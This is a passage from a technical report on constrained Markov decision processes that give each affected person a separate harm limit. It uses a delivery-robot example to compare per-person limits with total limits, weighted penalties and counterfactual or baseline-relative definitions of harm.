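# Per-person harm limits in constrained Markov decision processes

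## Constrained decision problems with one limit per person

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) models an agent that makes a sequence of choices and tries to maximize its reward while keeping certain costs under fixed limits. The costs can be anything a designer wants to hold down, such as energy use, network delay, the risk of a collision or harm to people. If each person the agent affects has their own cost function and limit, the agent has to respect each limit separately and cannot make up for harming one person by helping another. Each such person is called a *protected person*, and K is the number of protected people.

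### The decision process and its limits

In an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP), an agent in state s takes action a, collects the reward r(s,a), and moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a). The process is called "Markov" because the reward and the next state depend only on the current state and action, so the state must include anything from the past that still matters. A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state. A deterministic policy always picks the same action in the same state.

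Rewards arrive over time, and a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later ones count for less: a reward t steps away counts for γ^t of its face value. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps off still counts for about 37%. The expected return of a policy is

J_r(π) = E[ r(s_0,a_0) + γ r(s_1,a_1) + γ² r(s_2,a_2) + … ],

where the average runs over the starting state (which follows a fixed distribution μ), the policy's own dice and the accidents of the environment.

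Now add cost functions c_1, …, c_K. The number c_i(s,a) is the loss that person i suffers when the agent takes action a in state s, and J_i(π) is that person's expected discounted total: the same formula, with c_i in place of r. What ought to count as a loss, and compared with what, is a harder question than the notation suggests; for the moment, take c_i as known. The problem is then to

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_i(π) ≤ b_i for every i = 1, …, K.

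The limit b_i is the largest loss the agent may impose on person i. A policy is feasible if it meets all K limits, and a problem is feasible if such a policy exists. Person i's slack is b_i − J_i(π), and a policy violates that person's limit when the slack is negative.

Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, credit the framework to Eitan Altman's 1999 book, *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. *Denumerable Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Finite Approximations* (1994) already included the linear program below, for problems with countably many states.

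The costs in a CMDP need not be about people, and usually they are not. Balakrishnan, Bi and Soh (2022), in *SCALES*, criticize ordinary CMDPs for not separating the outcomes of different stakeholders. They give each stakeholder a separate reward function, then combine these through a social welfare function, such as the minimum, subject to fairness constraints. Per-person limits put the separation into the constraints themselves, with the index i running over people.

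### Why side-effect research has reason to want them

Negative side effects are the damage an agent does while pursuing its goal because its model or objective leaves something out. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, describe a self-driving car that yields to pedestrians, obeys the traffic rules and drives optimally with respect to travel time, but soaks people beside the road by driving through a puddle at speed.

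The obvious way to limit harm is to subtract a penalty from the reward, but the size of the penalty is hard to choose. Saisubramanian and colleagues note that the trade-off is especially awkward when the task and the side effect are measured in different units, such as minutes and wet coats. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates the same problem with an agent that loses 100 points for a collision but may still choose to collide if it expects to earn more elsewhere. In that book's account, a constraint separates "what we want" from "what must not happen".

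A second worry, more specific to harm between people, is that an agent may offset harm with benefits. In *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) add other people's expected future welfare to the agent's reward, weighted by what they call caring coefficients. In one version, the agent gets no credit for leaving anyone better off than at the start, which should discourage offsetting. Yet they concede that the best policy might still cause side effects and then do "just enough good to counterbalance them". Separate limits for each person prevent the agent from offsetting harm to one person by helping another. Whether a later benefit to Ana may cancel an earlier harm to her depends on how one defines her loss.

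### A delivery robot

Ana and Ben live in a district where a robot makes one delivery a day. It has three routes to choose from.

| Route | Reward | Loss to Ana | Loss to Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| C (the long way round) | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Each person's expected daily loss may be at most 1. Without these limits, the robot would take route A every day and earn 10, but Ana's expected loss would be four times her limit. Always taking B would do the same to Ben. Always taking C harms nobody and earns 2. The robot can earn considerably more than 2 within the limits, and we can use the occupancy measure to find out how.

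### Occupancy measures and the linear program

The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted share of time that the policy spends on each state-action pair:

x(s,a) = (1−γ) Σ_t γ^t Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a).

The factor (1−γ) makes the shares add up to 1. Once one knows x, the return needs nothing more than a weighted average of the rewards,

(1−γ) J_r(π) = Σ_{s,a} x(s,a) r(s,a),

and the same holds for each J_i with c_i in place of r. So reward and losses are all linear in x. They are not linear in the policy itself, because a change to the action probabilities in one state also changes how often the agent visits every other state.

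Not every table of shares is possible, of course. The agent can only spend time in a state if it starts there or arrives there, which gives one equation for each state s:

Σ_a x(s,a) = (1−γ) μ(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} P(s|s′,a′) x(s′,a′).

The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) goes through the proof that the non-negative solutions of these equations are exactly the occupancy measures, with none missing and none spurious. The same argument settles a question about memory. Take any policy at all, including one that looks back over its whole history before each choice, and compute its x. Then build a memoryless policy by the rule

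π(a|s) = x(s,a) / Σ_{a′} x(s,a′),

with any action probabilities one likes in states that never occur. The new policy has the same occupancy measure, hence the same reward and the same loss for every person. In a standard CMDP, then, the agent gains nothing by remembering.

The whole problem is now a linear program, which Varagapriya (2025), in *Transition Uncertainties in Constrained Markov Decision Models*, writes out for K cost limits. In the present notation:

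- choose x(s,a) ≥ 0 to maximise Σ x(s,a) r(s,a),
- subject to the flow equation above for every state,
- and Σ x(s,a) c_i(s,a) ≤ (1−γ) b_i for every protected person i.

A standard solver finds the best x, and the division rule turns it back into a policy. Each further protected person adds one inequality.

The factor (1−γ) on the right of the last line is easy to omit. Kushwaha and colleagues omit it, scaling the occupancy measure but comparing the resulting cost with the unscaled limit. Scaling the reward doesn't change which policy is optimal, but failing to scale the limit at γ = 0.99 would let every person bear a hundred times the intended loss.

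Later arguments lean on one property of this program, its convexity. Take two policies and toss a fair coin at the very start to decide which one to follow for good. The occupancy measure of the mixture is the average of the two, and so are its reward and its losses. If both policies respect Ana's limit, the mixture does too, because an average of two numbers below b_i is itself below b_i. The feasible occupancy measures therefore form a convex set with flat sides, and each new limit slices a piece off it with one more flat cut. Such a set has no local peaks to trap a search: an x that no small feasible change can improve is the best there is. (Averaging the action probabilities state by state is a different operation, and in a problem with several states it can give different losses.)

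This works only if everyone shares the same γ. If each person has a separate discount factor, no single x works for all of them. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* cites a 2000 theorem by Eugene Feinberg that even deciding whether a feasible policy exists is then NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known and most computer scientists doubt there is one.

### The solution for the robot

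Every day looks like every other, so the robot's problem has a single state and the flow equation shrinks to a statement that the shares add up to 1. Write a, b and c for the shares of the three routes. A daily limit of 1 corresponds to a discounted total of b_i = 1/(1−γ), and the scaling cancels. The program is to

maximise 10a + 8b + 2c subject to 4a ≤ 1, 4b ≤ 1, a + b + c = 1, with no share below zero.

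Substituting c = 1 − a − b turns the reward into 2 + 8a + 6b. Both coefficients are positive, so the robot should raise a and b as far as the limits allow, to a quarter each. That leaves half the days for route C. The reward is 2.5 + 2 + 1 = 5.5 a day, and Ana and Ben each lose exactly 1 in expectation.

Among policies that always take the same route, only C is feasible, with a reward of 2. Randomising adds the remaining 3.5. Optimal policies for constrained problems typically randomise, but *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that a feasible problem with M constraints has an optimal memoryless policy that uses at most M more actions than a deterministic one. The robot's problem has two constraints, so it needs at most 1 + 2 = 3 routes, and the solution uses all three.

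People may reasonably dislike a policy that chooses at random who is harmed each day. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* grants that randomising is hard to justify where operators must explain what their system did, but it also shows that checking whether any deterministic policy is feasible is NP-hard in general. The robot's problem is small enough to solve with a fixed rota of C, C, A, B, repeated every four days. This needs only a count of the days, which can go into the state. At γ = 0.99, the rota gives Ana a discounted daily loss of 0.995 and Ben 0.985, and earns about 5.47. However, Ana knows she will lose 4 on the third day of each cycle, whereas under the random policy her expected loss each morning is 1.

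Both schemes satisfy the CMDP, since its limits apply to an expectation taken once, at the start. Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, object that a policy can meet such a limit and still behave unacceptably after certain histories, because low-cost runs offset high-cost ones in the average. They instead require the expected cost from every reachable point onwards to stay under a bound for the current state.

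That change makes memory useful again. In their example, the process starts in one of two states with equal probability and moves to a common third state, where one action earns 1 and costs 1. The bound on future cost is 0 from the first starting state and 1 from the second. A memoryless policy must behave the same way in the third state wherever it came from, so it can never take that action. A policy that remembers its starting state can take the action whenever it started in the second state, and so collect the reward half the time. Gan and Mandal prove that finding even a nearly optimal memoryless policy is NP-hard under such bounds, but they also give an efficient method for policies with memory.

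The starting distribution matters in ordinary CMDPs as well. An unconstrained MDP always has a policy that is best from every starting state, but a constrained one may not. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives a two-state example in which the best probability of staying put is 2/3 if the agent starts in the left-hand state with probability 3/4, and 1 if it always starts there. A protected person's limit may therefore hold on average over starting states but fail for the one that actually occurs.

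### Affected people and acting agents

Searches for "one constraint per agent" mostly turn up work on safe multi-agent learning, which is a different problem from setting one limit per person. It studies several agents that act at once, and the constraints usually belong to those agents. *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (MACPO; Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) models the problem as a constrained Markov game. All the agents share one reward, but each incurs its own costs, which depend on the state and on that agent's own action. Other agents can affect those costs only indirectly, by changing the state. In the paper's example, a car runs a red light, and the traffic that follows creates hazards for everyone else a little later.

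Ana has no action set or policy in the robot's problem, and the harm to her comes from the robot's actions. In MACPO's terms, the robot is the only agent and has two cost functions, one for the harm to Ana and one for the harm to Ben.

With more than one robot, the two readings protect Ana differently. Suppose two robots serve the district, and each has a limit of 1 on the expected loss that its own trips cause Ana. Both can comply while she bears an expected loss of 2. A limit that protects Ana has to apply to a cost function that depends on both robots' actions. *SafeDiSTL* (2026) uses a joint cost of this kind, but it has only one cost and one budget for the whole team. If that cost were the sum of the harms to Ana and Ben, the budget would not determine how the harm is divided between them. *Distributed primal-dual algorithm for constrained multi-agent reinforcement learning under coupled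 policies* (2025) uses the term "individual safety constraints", but the individuals are again the learning agents.

The side-effect literature is closer to the per-person reading. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019) does not assume that the others are computational or that they learn in any particular way. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues let other agents act alongside the first, but on fixed policies, so their behaviour becomes part of the environment and the problem stays Markovian. A CMDP with per-person limits needs the same assumption. Ana may move about and react to the robot, as long as the transition probabilities P already describe how. If she studies the robot's policy and changes her habits in response, P changes with the policy, and the linear program no longer describes her situation.

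## How a person's loss is defined

A limit protects Ana only as well as her cost function measures what happens to her. Suppose the robot takes route A on Monday, which has a cost of 4 for her, and brings her a gift worth 4 on Tuesday. If the designer allows negative costs, her discounted total at γ = 0.99 is 4 − 3.96 = 0.04, which almost any limit would allow. If gains count as zero, her total is 4. The linear program can handle either definition, so the designer has to decide whether Ana's gains can offset her losses.

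### Charging the loss directly

The simplest definition of person i's loss, L_i(π), is the expected discounted cost J_i(π) that this report has used so far. This works well if the designer can list the harms in advance and the agent causes all of them. But the cost function counts any harm to Ana, whatever its cause. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and rain adds 3 to Ana's cost whichever route the robot takes. She then loses an average of 1.5 a day from rain alone. Her limit is 1, so no policy is feasible, even though route C is harmless. Raising the limit to 2.5 allows for the rain, but in a dry district the robot could then cause the full 2.5 itself.

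Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker (2024) explain in *Do No Harm* that the usual training method raises the penalty for violating a limit until the agent complies. If the agent starts in a state where it cannot comply, the penalty keeps growing and destabilises learning. Designers often avoid this by starting the agent only in safe states, but then it rarely visits states close to unsafe ones and may behave badly there.

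Holding the agent responsible only for losses it causes requires comparing Ana's outcome with a baseline, such as her starting position or her outcome under a different policy.

### A fall in the person's own value function

A person's value function V_i(s) is the total reward that person i can expect from state s onwards, by their own standards. If it is lower when the robot stops, in state s_T, than when the robot started, in state s_0, the drop can serve as the loss:

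L_i(π) = E[ max(0, V_i(s_0) − V_i(s_T)) ].

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues build their reward bonus for other people's welfare from such value functions, and the agent collects it, discounted, on reaching a final state s′. With one known value function per person, the main versions of the bonus are:

- the sum, Σ_i α_i V_i(s′);
- the worst-off person, min_i α_i V_i(s′);
- no credit for gains, α Σ_i p_i min(V_i(s′), V_i(s_0)).

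The α are the caring coefficients, and the p_i are probabilities that add up to 1. In the paper, these probabilities can also express uncertainty about what a single person values. The no-credit version is the closest to a limit on loss. Since min(x, y) equals y − max(0, y − x), the bonus is a constant minus a weighted sum of the falls in value. A per-person limit would instead cap each fall separately.

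In the worst-off version, if values are positive, a larger α_i makes person i look better off, so the agent is less likely to treat them as the worst-off person. The coefficients work as intended when values are negative, as in a gridworld where each step has a reward of −1.

One of the paper's gridworlds has a doll that several agents want to play with, one after another. The first agent decides where to leave it. If it maximises the sum of the value functions, it leaves the doll near most of the others. If it maximises the lowest value function, it reduces the distance for whoever is furthest away. If it gets no credit for gains, it leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would put another agent at a disadvantage.

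In a second gridworld, the shortest way to the exit crosses agent 2's garden, and agent 2 loses 20 points if the garden is trampled. When agent 2's coefficient is 0, the acting agent walks through the garden, and when it is 1, the acting agent goes round. At 10, the acting agent builds a fence, giving up 50 points and forcing agent 3 to take the long way too. The acting agent counts agent 3's extra steps, but the weight it puts on harm to agent 2 outweighs them. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) suggests giving larger coefficients to people with lower expected returns, but harm to one person can then still be traded against harm to another.

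The third gridworld has two agents who need the same key to build a box. If the first agent keeps the key, it scores −24 and the second scores −123. Returning the key takes one extra step, which lowers the first agent's score by 1 point and raises the second's by 90, so the first agent returns it only if its caring coefficient exceeds 1/90. A very small coefficient is therefore enough to prevent most of the harm in this gridworld. If the coefficient exceeds 1, the first agent lets the second use the key first, which lowers its own score from −25 to −33 and raises the second's from −33 to −25.

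Measuring loss from the starting state gives the wrong result when the person's situation would have changed anyway. Suppose Ana is recovering from an illness, and her value would rise from 10 to 16 if the robot left her alone. If the robot disturbs her and she reaches only 11, the formula records no loss. If she would have declined from 10 to 7 anyway, the formula attributes a loss of 3 to the robot that it didn't cause. The formula also misses any suffering that is over by the time the robot stops, since V_i(s_T) covers only what happens after that point.

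Penalizing an agent for harm only when it finishes can also make never finishing its best policy. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that their agent will finish if there is no discounting, every step has a negative reward and some policy is certain to finish. A delivery robot that receives a positive reward every day does not meet those conditions.

### A shortfall against a baseline policy

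Instead of comparing Ana's position with where she started, the designer can compare it with what she would have had under a baseline policy π_b, such as current practice. Let G_i(π) be the total benefit that person i can expect under policy π. The loss is then

L_i(π) = G_i(π_b) − G_i(π).

G_i(π_b) is a fixed number, so the loss is still linear in the occupancy measure, apart from a constant that can be moved into the limit. Rain falls under both policies, so the harm it does to Ana cancels out.

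Satija, Thomas and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, develop a guarantee of this kind for an agent that cannot experiment and has only records of the baseline policy at work. There are several objectives, each with its own return J_k. A new policy is acceptable if, given the data D,

Pr( J_k(π) − J_k(π_b) > −b for every k | D ) > 1 − δ.

Here b is a small tolerance and δ is the accepted risk of failure. Among acceptable policies, the method looks for the one with the highest weighted sum of objectives, using user-supplied weights. The objectives in the paper are reward signals such as patient survival, but the same formula could have one objective per person.

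One of their two algorithms improves the policy state by state. It may move probability towards better actions only if the estimated effect on every objective is at least zero. It also limits the total departure from the baseline, and departures count for more where data are scarce. The baseline always satisfies both conditions, so there is always at least one policy the algorithm can choose. Their other algorithm estimates each objective's return from the records and requires a cautious lower estimate to match the baseline.

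They tested both new algorithms on 100 random gridworlds, with an accepted failure risk of 10%. An agent that only maximised the weighted sum often did worse than the baseline on at least one objective, however much data it had. Both algorithms kept failures below 10%, though the first failed more often when its budget was looser.

Satija and colleagues also applied the algorithms to the records of 20,954 intensive-care patients with sepsis. One objective scored survival and the other penalised treatments that clinicians had rarely used. With all the weight on survival, the unconstrained policy raised the estimated survival score from the clinicians' 65 to 98 but doubled the penalty for rare treatments from 14 to 28. The first of the new algorithms kept the penalty at 13 and scored 66 on survival. These scores are estimates from past records, and the researchers warn that they are not evidence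 that the policies are ready for use.

If the baseline already harms someone, the limit does not protect that person. Suppose the delivery robot currently takes route A every day, and each person may lose at most 1 a day relative to that. Ana's measured loss from staying on route A is then zero, so the robot can keep earning 10 while she bears a loss of 4. If the baseline is route B, the limit protects Ana but not Ben. The best policy then takes A a quarter of the time and B the rest, and earns 8.5. The original answer of 5.5 holds only if the baseline is route C.

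Comparing averages can also hide harm that the agent causes. Suppose a car is equally likely to meet a dry road or ice. The baseline policy doesn't crash on the dry road but crashes with severity 4 on ice, for an average severity of 2. A new policy crashes with severity 2 on both roads. Its average is the same, so it passes the test, even though it causes a crash on the dry road that the baseline would have avoided.

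### Counterfactual harm

Under what philosophers call the counterfactual comparative account, a decision harms a person if and only if she would have been better off without it. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) gives this definition and measures harm against a default decision. If Y_i(a) is the outcome for person i under action a, and a′ is the reference action, the expected harm is

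h_i(a) = E[ max(0, Y_i(a′) − Y_i(a)) ].

The definition takes the maximum in each case before averaging, so Ana's gains in some cases cannot offset her losses in others.

Vaskov and colleagues turn this into a constraint on a learning agent. They assume it has a safe default policy μ, such as braking as hard as possible. Let ξ stand for everything that chance decides, and let g_π(ξ) be the worst discounted violation when policy π meets that particular luck. In simplified form, the harm is

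H = E_ξ[ max(0, g_π(ξ) − max(0, g_μ(ξ))) ],

and the constraint requires it to be zero at every point along the way. If the default policy would have crashed just as badly, the agent pays nothing. In the example with the two roads, the new policy's harm is 2 on the dry road and 0 on ice, so it fails.

The calculation replays the simulation for the next four or five steps with the same random events and the default policy in control, then uses a learned estimate for the rest. This added 5% to training time in one experiment and 25% in the other.

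The first experiment had a rover on a U-shaped track with uncertain grip, and the second had a truck parking a trailer. Many runs began in states where the default policy could not avoid a violation.

| Constraint | Rover: chance of harm | Rover: success | Truck: chance of harm | Truck: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than the default policy on average | 6% | 96% | 23% | 79% |
| No counterfactual harm, by severity | 5% | 96% | 11% | 93% |
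| No counterfactual harm, by probability | 2% | 99% | 17% | 93% |

Both counterfactual versions caused less harm than the constraint on averages, but neither version outperformed the other in both experiments. The constraints concerned track boundaries and obstacles rather than people, and Vaskov and colleagues designed the default policies by hand.

A poor default policy also makes the constraint too lenient. If braking would have led to a collision, an equally bad collision counts as no loss, even if the agent could have steered clear. The learned policies avoided some violations that the default policy did not, so some of the violations that would not have counted as losses were avoidable.

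### Averages over a population

*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) applies the same idea to patients. In its example, four patients each receive either surgery or medication at two points in time. Surgery both times gives the highest total outcome, 30, but the harm rate is 1/2, meaning half the decisions leave a patient worse off than medication would have. Surgery followed by medication lowers the total to 29 and the harm rate to 1/4.

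The total cannot show this because an average effect is the average gain minus the average harm. If 99 people gain 1 and one person loses 50, the average effect is 0.49, the same as under a policy that gives everyone 0.49 and harms nobody. An average over a group hides losses within the group in the same way. With a separate limit for each person, outcomes are averaged only over that person's own good and bad luck.

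Li and colleagues do not set a limit for each patient. They subtract a penalty from the outcome at each step,

R_t(a) = Y_t(a) − β · HR(X_t; a, a′),

where HR is the probability that a patient in state X_t does worse under a than under the reference action a′. They show that the resulting policy also solves a constrained problem, with a limit on the discounted total of harm rates across the population. But that limit equals whatever harm the penalised policy happens to cause, so the designer learns it only after choosing β. It also doesn't control who is harmed. In the four-patient example, everyone is in the same state at the first decision, so a policy that sees only the state cannot single out the patients whom surgery would harm.

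Estimating the harm rate is difficult because each patient receives only one of the treatments. Suppose two treatments each work for half of all patients. Switching from one to the other harms nobody if they work for the same half, but harms half of the patients if they work for opposite halves. A trial that gives each patient one treatment would produce the same data in both cases.

Li and colleagues fill the gap with an assumption. They use a copula, a function that joins separate probability distributions into a joint one, and choose a correlation ρ between a patient's outcomes under the two actions. With a Gaussian copula and normally distributed outcomes, the harm rate is

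HR = Φ( (r(a′) − r(a)) / σ ), where σ² = σ_a² + σ_a′² − 2ρ σ_a σ_a′.

Here r is the average outcome in the patient's state, σ_a and σ_a′ are the standard deviations of the two outcomes, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose action a is better than a′ by 1 on average and both standard deviations are 1. The harm rate is then 24% if ρ = 0 and 16% if ρ = 0.5, and it approaches zero as ρ approaches 1. The data cannot determine ρ, so Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of values.

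The experiment used 8,916 synthetic HIV patients. With ρ = 0 and β = 5, the penalty reduced the estimated harm rate from 0.268 to 0.081, while the average outcome fell from 6.06 to 5.11. The results were similar for other values of ρ. However, the unpenalised policy's reported harm rate is the same for every ρ, although the formula implies that it should change. This suggests that ρ varied when the policies were trained but not when they were scored. If so, the experiment does not show how much the harm estimates depend on ρ.

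Their definition also compares only the immediate outcomes of the two actions. It counts a treatment as harmless if it helps today but leaves the patient in a worse state tomorrow, and tomorrow's comparison then starts from that worse state. Vaskov and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing whole futures.

### Choosing the reference

Any counterfactual definition needs a reference for comparison, and experts disagree about how to choose it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, treat the default action as part of the question and offer no general method for choosing it. For a patient with a treatable disease, they take no treatment as the default. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, object that where effective treatments exist, comparing the patient's outcome with being cured is more reasonable. If a patient would have died without treatment,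 a treatment that fails to save them does no harm by the first standard but may do harm by the second.

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) has a similar example, in which Veronica rescues Betty but breaks her arm. Veronica has harmed Betty if the default is a rescue without injury, but not if the default is no rescue. The same per-person limit b_i can therefore be strict or lenient depending on which default is used as the reference, so the designer needs to state and defend both the limit and the reference.

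### Errors in the measured loss

Even with the right definition, the designer may get a person's costs wrong. Suppose the measured cost differs from the true cost by at most ε at each step. The discounted total can then be wrong by up to ε/(1−γ), and a policy that meets the measured limit only guarantees

J_i(π) ≤ b_i + ε/(1−γ).

At γ = 0.99, an error of 0.1 per step can add 10 to the total. The designer can lower the limit by the same amount in advance, but this reduces reward and may leave no feasible policy. Errors may not cancel out, because the program favours actions with low estimated harm, including those whose harm the designer has underestimated.

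In the delivery example, suppose the designer estimates Ana's loss from route A as 2 when it is actually 4. The robot will take that route half the time and earn 7.5, and Ana's true loss will be 2, twice her limit. Ben's loss stays at 1 because his limit depends on his own cost function. With separate limits, an error in measuring one person's loss therefore doesn't invalidate another person's guarantee, as long as the problem remains feasible.

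People may also have reason to exaggerate their losses. If Ana claims that she loses 8 when the robot takes route A, the robot takes it only one day in eight. Her true loss falls from 1 to 0.5, and the robot's reward falls from 5.5 to 4.5. If she also claims to lose 2 whenever the robot takes route C, no policy can meet both limits, so her false report removes Ben's guarantee as well.

An agent that cannot ask people what they value has to estimate it. In *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, the agent estimates how good someone else's position is by applying its own value function as if the two had swapped places. It then weighs this estimate against its own interests. In a gridworld where a robot and a cat could injure each other, robots that gave less weight to their own interests harmed the cat less often, but they learned more slowly and survived for less time.

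The method relies on the robot and the cat disliking the same things. A robot may earn a reward for plugging itself into a wall, but a cat would not enjoy doing so. The paper suggests letting others signal when something has hurt them badly, which would help correct honest mistakes but would also let them exaggerate.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk in their own method. If the value functions are wrong, the designer may believe that a policy protects people's wellbeing when it does not. The limits would appear to hold because every calculation uses the same mistaken values.

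## Separate limits compared with a weighted sum of harms

Once the designer has decided what counts as a loss to Ana and to Ben, there are two simpler alternatives to giving each of them a limit. The designer could set one limit on their combined loss, or subtract a penalty from the reward for every unit of loss. Both methods let the robot choose who bears the harm.

### One limit on the total

In the delivery example, Ana and Ben each have a limit of 1, so their losses can add up to 2. Let a, b and c again be the shares of the three routes. If a single limit of 2 on the sum replaces the separate limits, the robot maximises 2 + 8a + 6b subject to 4a + 4b ≤ 2. Routes A and B count equally towards the limit, but A earns more, so the robot never takes B. It takes A half the time and C the other half, and earns 6 a day instead of 5.5. Ana's expected loss is 2 and Ben's is 0.

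The best policy under a limit on total harm earns at least as much reward as the best policy under separate limits that add up to it, because any policy that meets the separate limits also meets the total. *Safe Entropic Agents under Team Constraints* (Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in training by limiting collisions either for a whole team or for each agent, with each agent given an equal share of the team's limit. The team limit did better in one of the two tasks. The limits applied to the acting agents, so nobody in the experiment was in Ana's position. In the robot's case, the extra 0.5 comes entirely from moving Ben's share of the harm onto Ana.

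### One weight for all harm

Now drop the limits and subtract w points for each unit of loss, whoever suffers it. The routes score as follows:

- A: 10 − 4w
- B: 8 − 4w
- C: 2

Route B always scores 2 less than route A, so the robot never takes it. The robot always takes A if w is below 2 and always takes C if w is above 2. At exactly 2, A and C tie, and the robot may mix them in any proportion. The best mix that stays within Ana's limit takes A a quarter of the time and earns 4. No value of w gives the solution with separate limits, which earns 5.5.

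Like the collision penalty, a very large w can fail to limit harm if the rewards are high enough. At w = 100, the robot takes route A every day once the reward for that route exceeds 402. A limit of 1 keeps her expected loss at or below 1 whatever the reward.

### A weight for each person

Different weights for different people come closer. Put a weight of 2 on Ana's loss and 1.5 on Ben's:

- A: 10 − 2 × 4 = 2
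- B: 8 − 1.5 × 4 = 2
- C: 2

All three routes tie, so the solution with separate limits is now among the best policies. More generally, every feasible CMDP with finitely many states and actions has non-negative weights under which its solution also maximises the weighted score. These weights are the Lagrange multipliers, which primal-dual methods search for.

But every other policy also scores 2, including the one that takes route A every day. If Ana's weight is 1.99, route A scores 2.04 and the robot always takes it, while at 2.01 the robot never does. No pair of weights makes the robot prefer the split of a quarter, a quarter and a half to every other policy.

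The same trouble arises whenever the constrained solution has to randomise. Once the weights are fixed, the problem is an ordinary MDP, which always has an optimal deterministic policy, so some deterministic policy will tie with the constrained solution. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* compares this to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob plays each move a third of the time, Alice wins nothing on average whatever she does, but she has to play each move a third of the time herself to stop Bob from exploiting her. The robot likewise needs the policy that would still be best if the weights could change in response. If it took route A every day, the weight on Ana's loss would go up.

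*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with several states, in which an agent has a base and two sites to monitor. From the base it must go to one of the sites, and from a site it can either stay or return to base. It must spend at least a third of its time at each site, and otherwise as much time as possible at base. It can do this by tossing a fair coin at every choice. Suppose instead that the agent maximizes total points, with time at base worth 1 point and time at either site worth slightly less. It then returns to base after every visit and spends half its time there, which leaves too little for the sites. If time at the sites is worth slightly more than 1, the agent stays for good at whichever site it reaches first, and if it is worth exactly 1, every policy scores the same.

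A different reward function wouldn't help either if it depends only on the current state and action. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) shows that such rewards cannot, in general, express a broad class of goals that includes constrained MDPs.

### How much randomising the limits require

As described in the first section, an agent needs at most one extra action per limit. This follows from the linear program. Adding a slack variable to each limit turns it into an equation, so the program has |S| flow equations, one per state, and K equations for the limits. Suppose an optimal solution has more than |S| + K non-zero variables.

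1. There are more non-zero variables than equations, so one can change these variables together, in some fixed proportion, without breaking any equation.
2. The reward is linear. If the change lowered it, the opposite change would raise it, which is impossible at an optimum. So the reward stays the same in both directions.
3. The shares add up to 1, so as some rise others must fall. Keep going until a variable reaches zero.
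4. Repeat until at most |S| + K non-zero variables remain.

Some optimal policy therefore uses at most |S| + K state-action pairs. If the agent visits every state, it needs at least one action in each, which leaves at most K extra actions across all states. The bound of K also holds if the agent never visits some states, because their flow equations drop out. When the policy stays strictly below a limit, that limit's slack variable counts as one of the non-zero variables, so only limits that the policy meets exactly can force it to randomise.

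*Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves a matching result for long-run averages: when every deterministic policy eventually settles into a single set of recurring states, the agent never has to randomise in more than K states. It may still have to randomise every time it visits them. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* shows that the agent can avoid this with a policy that changes over time, randomises only during an initial period and is deterministic after that. For long-run averages in a model where the agent can get from any state to any other, *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) shows that the agent can randomise just once, at the start, by drawing one of at most r + 1 deterministic policies, where r is the number of independent limits that the solution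 meets exactly.

Ruling out randomisation altogether can greatly reduce the reward. Without a rota, the robot must take route C, which earns 2. It must still take C if both limits are raised to 3.9, because A and B each cause someone a harm of 4. With those limits, a robot that can randomise would earn 9.95. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* notes that the loss from requiring a deterministic policy can be as large as the gap between the best and the worst policy.

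Some designers will accept that loss of reward to avoid random behavior. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. For a broad class of limits, the paper presents an efficient algorithm that avoids the NP-hardness by approximating the best deterministic policy as closely as the designer wants. The algorithm makes such a policy easier to find but does not raise the reward that the best one can earn, so the robot would still earn 2.

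### What a lottery promises each person

The robot's solution is in effect a lottery over who gets harmed. Ana's expected loss, calculated before the draw, is guaranteed to be at most 1 a day, whatever happens to Ben and however much the robot earns.

The limit bounds Ana's expected loss, but on any particular day she loses either 4 or nothing. It also doesn't guarantee that she and Ben have the same chance of harm. If route B caused Ben a loss of 2 instead of 4, the robot would take it on half of all days, and Ben would be harmed twice as often as Ana for the same expected loss. If people care about how often they are harmed rather than how badly, the cost function should assign 1 to every harmful day.

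The timing of the draw matters a great deal to Ana, although the limits don't depend on it. The robot could draw once, at the start, and then choose A every day with probability 1/4, B every day with probability 1/4, and C every day otherwise. Her expected loss would be the same as with a daily draw. But over 100 days, ignoring discounting, her loss under a daily draw would average 100 with a standard deviation of about 17, while under a single draw it would be either 400 or zero. Preventing a loss of 400 would require a limit on her realised loss as well as her expected loss.

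Ana is still better off under a lottery with separate limits than under a fixed common weight below 2, where she bears all the harm every day.

### Maximising welfare instead

Another approach is to write a concern for the badly off into the objective. Cousins, Asadi and colleagues (2024), in *On Welfare-Centric Fair Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent whose actions affect g beneficiaries, each with a value function V_i. The agent maximises a welfare function of those values. One family is the power mean, for p ≤ 1:

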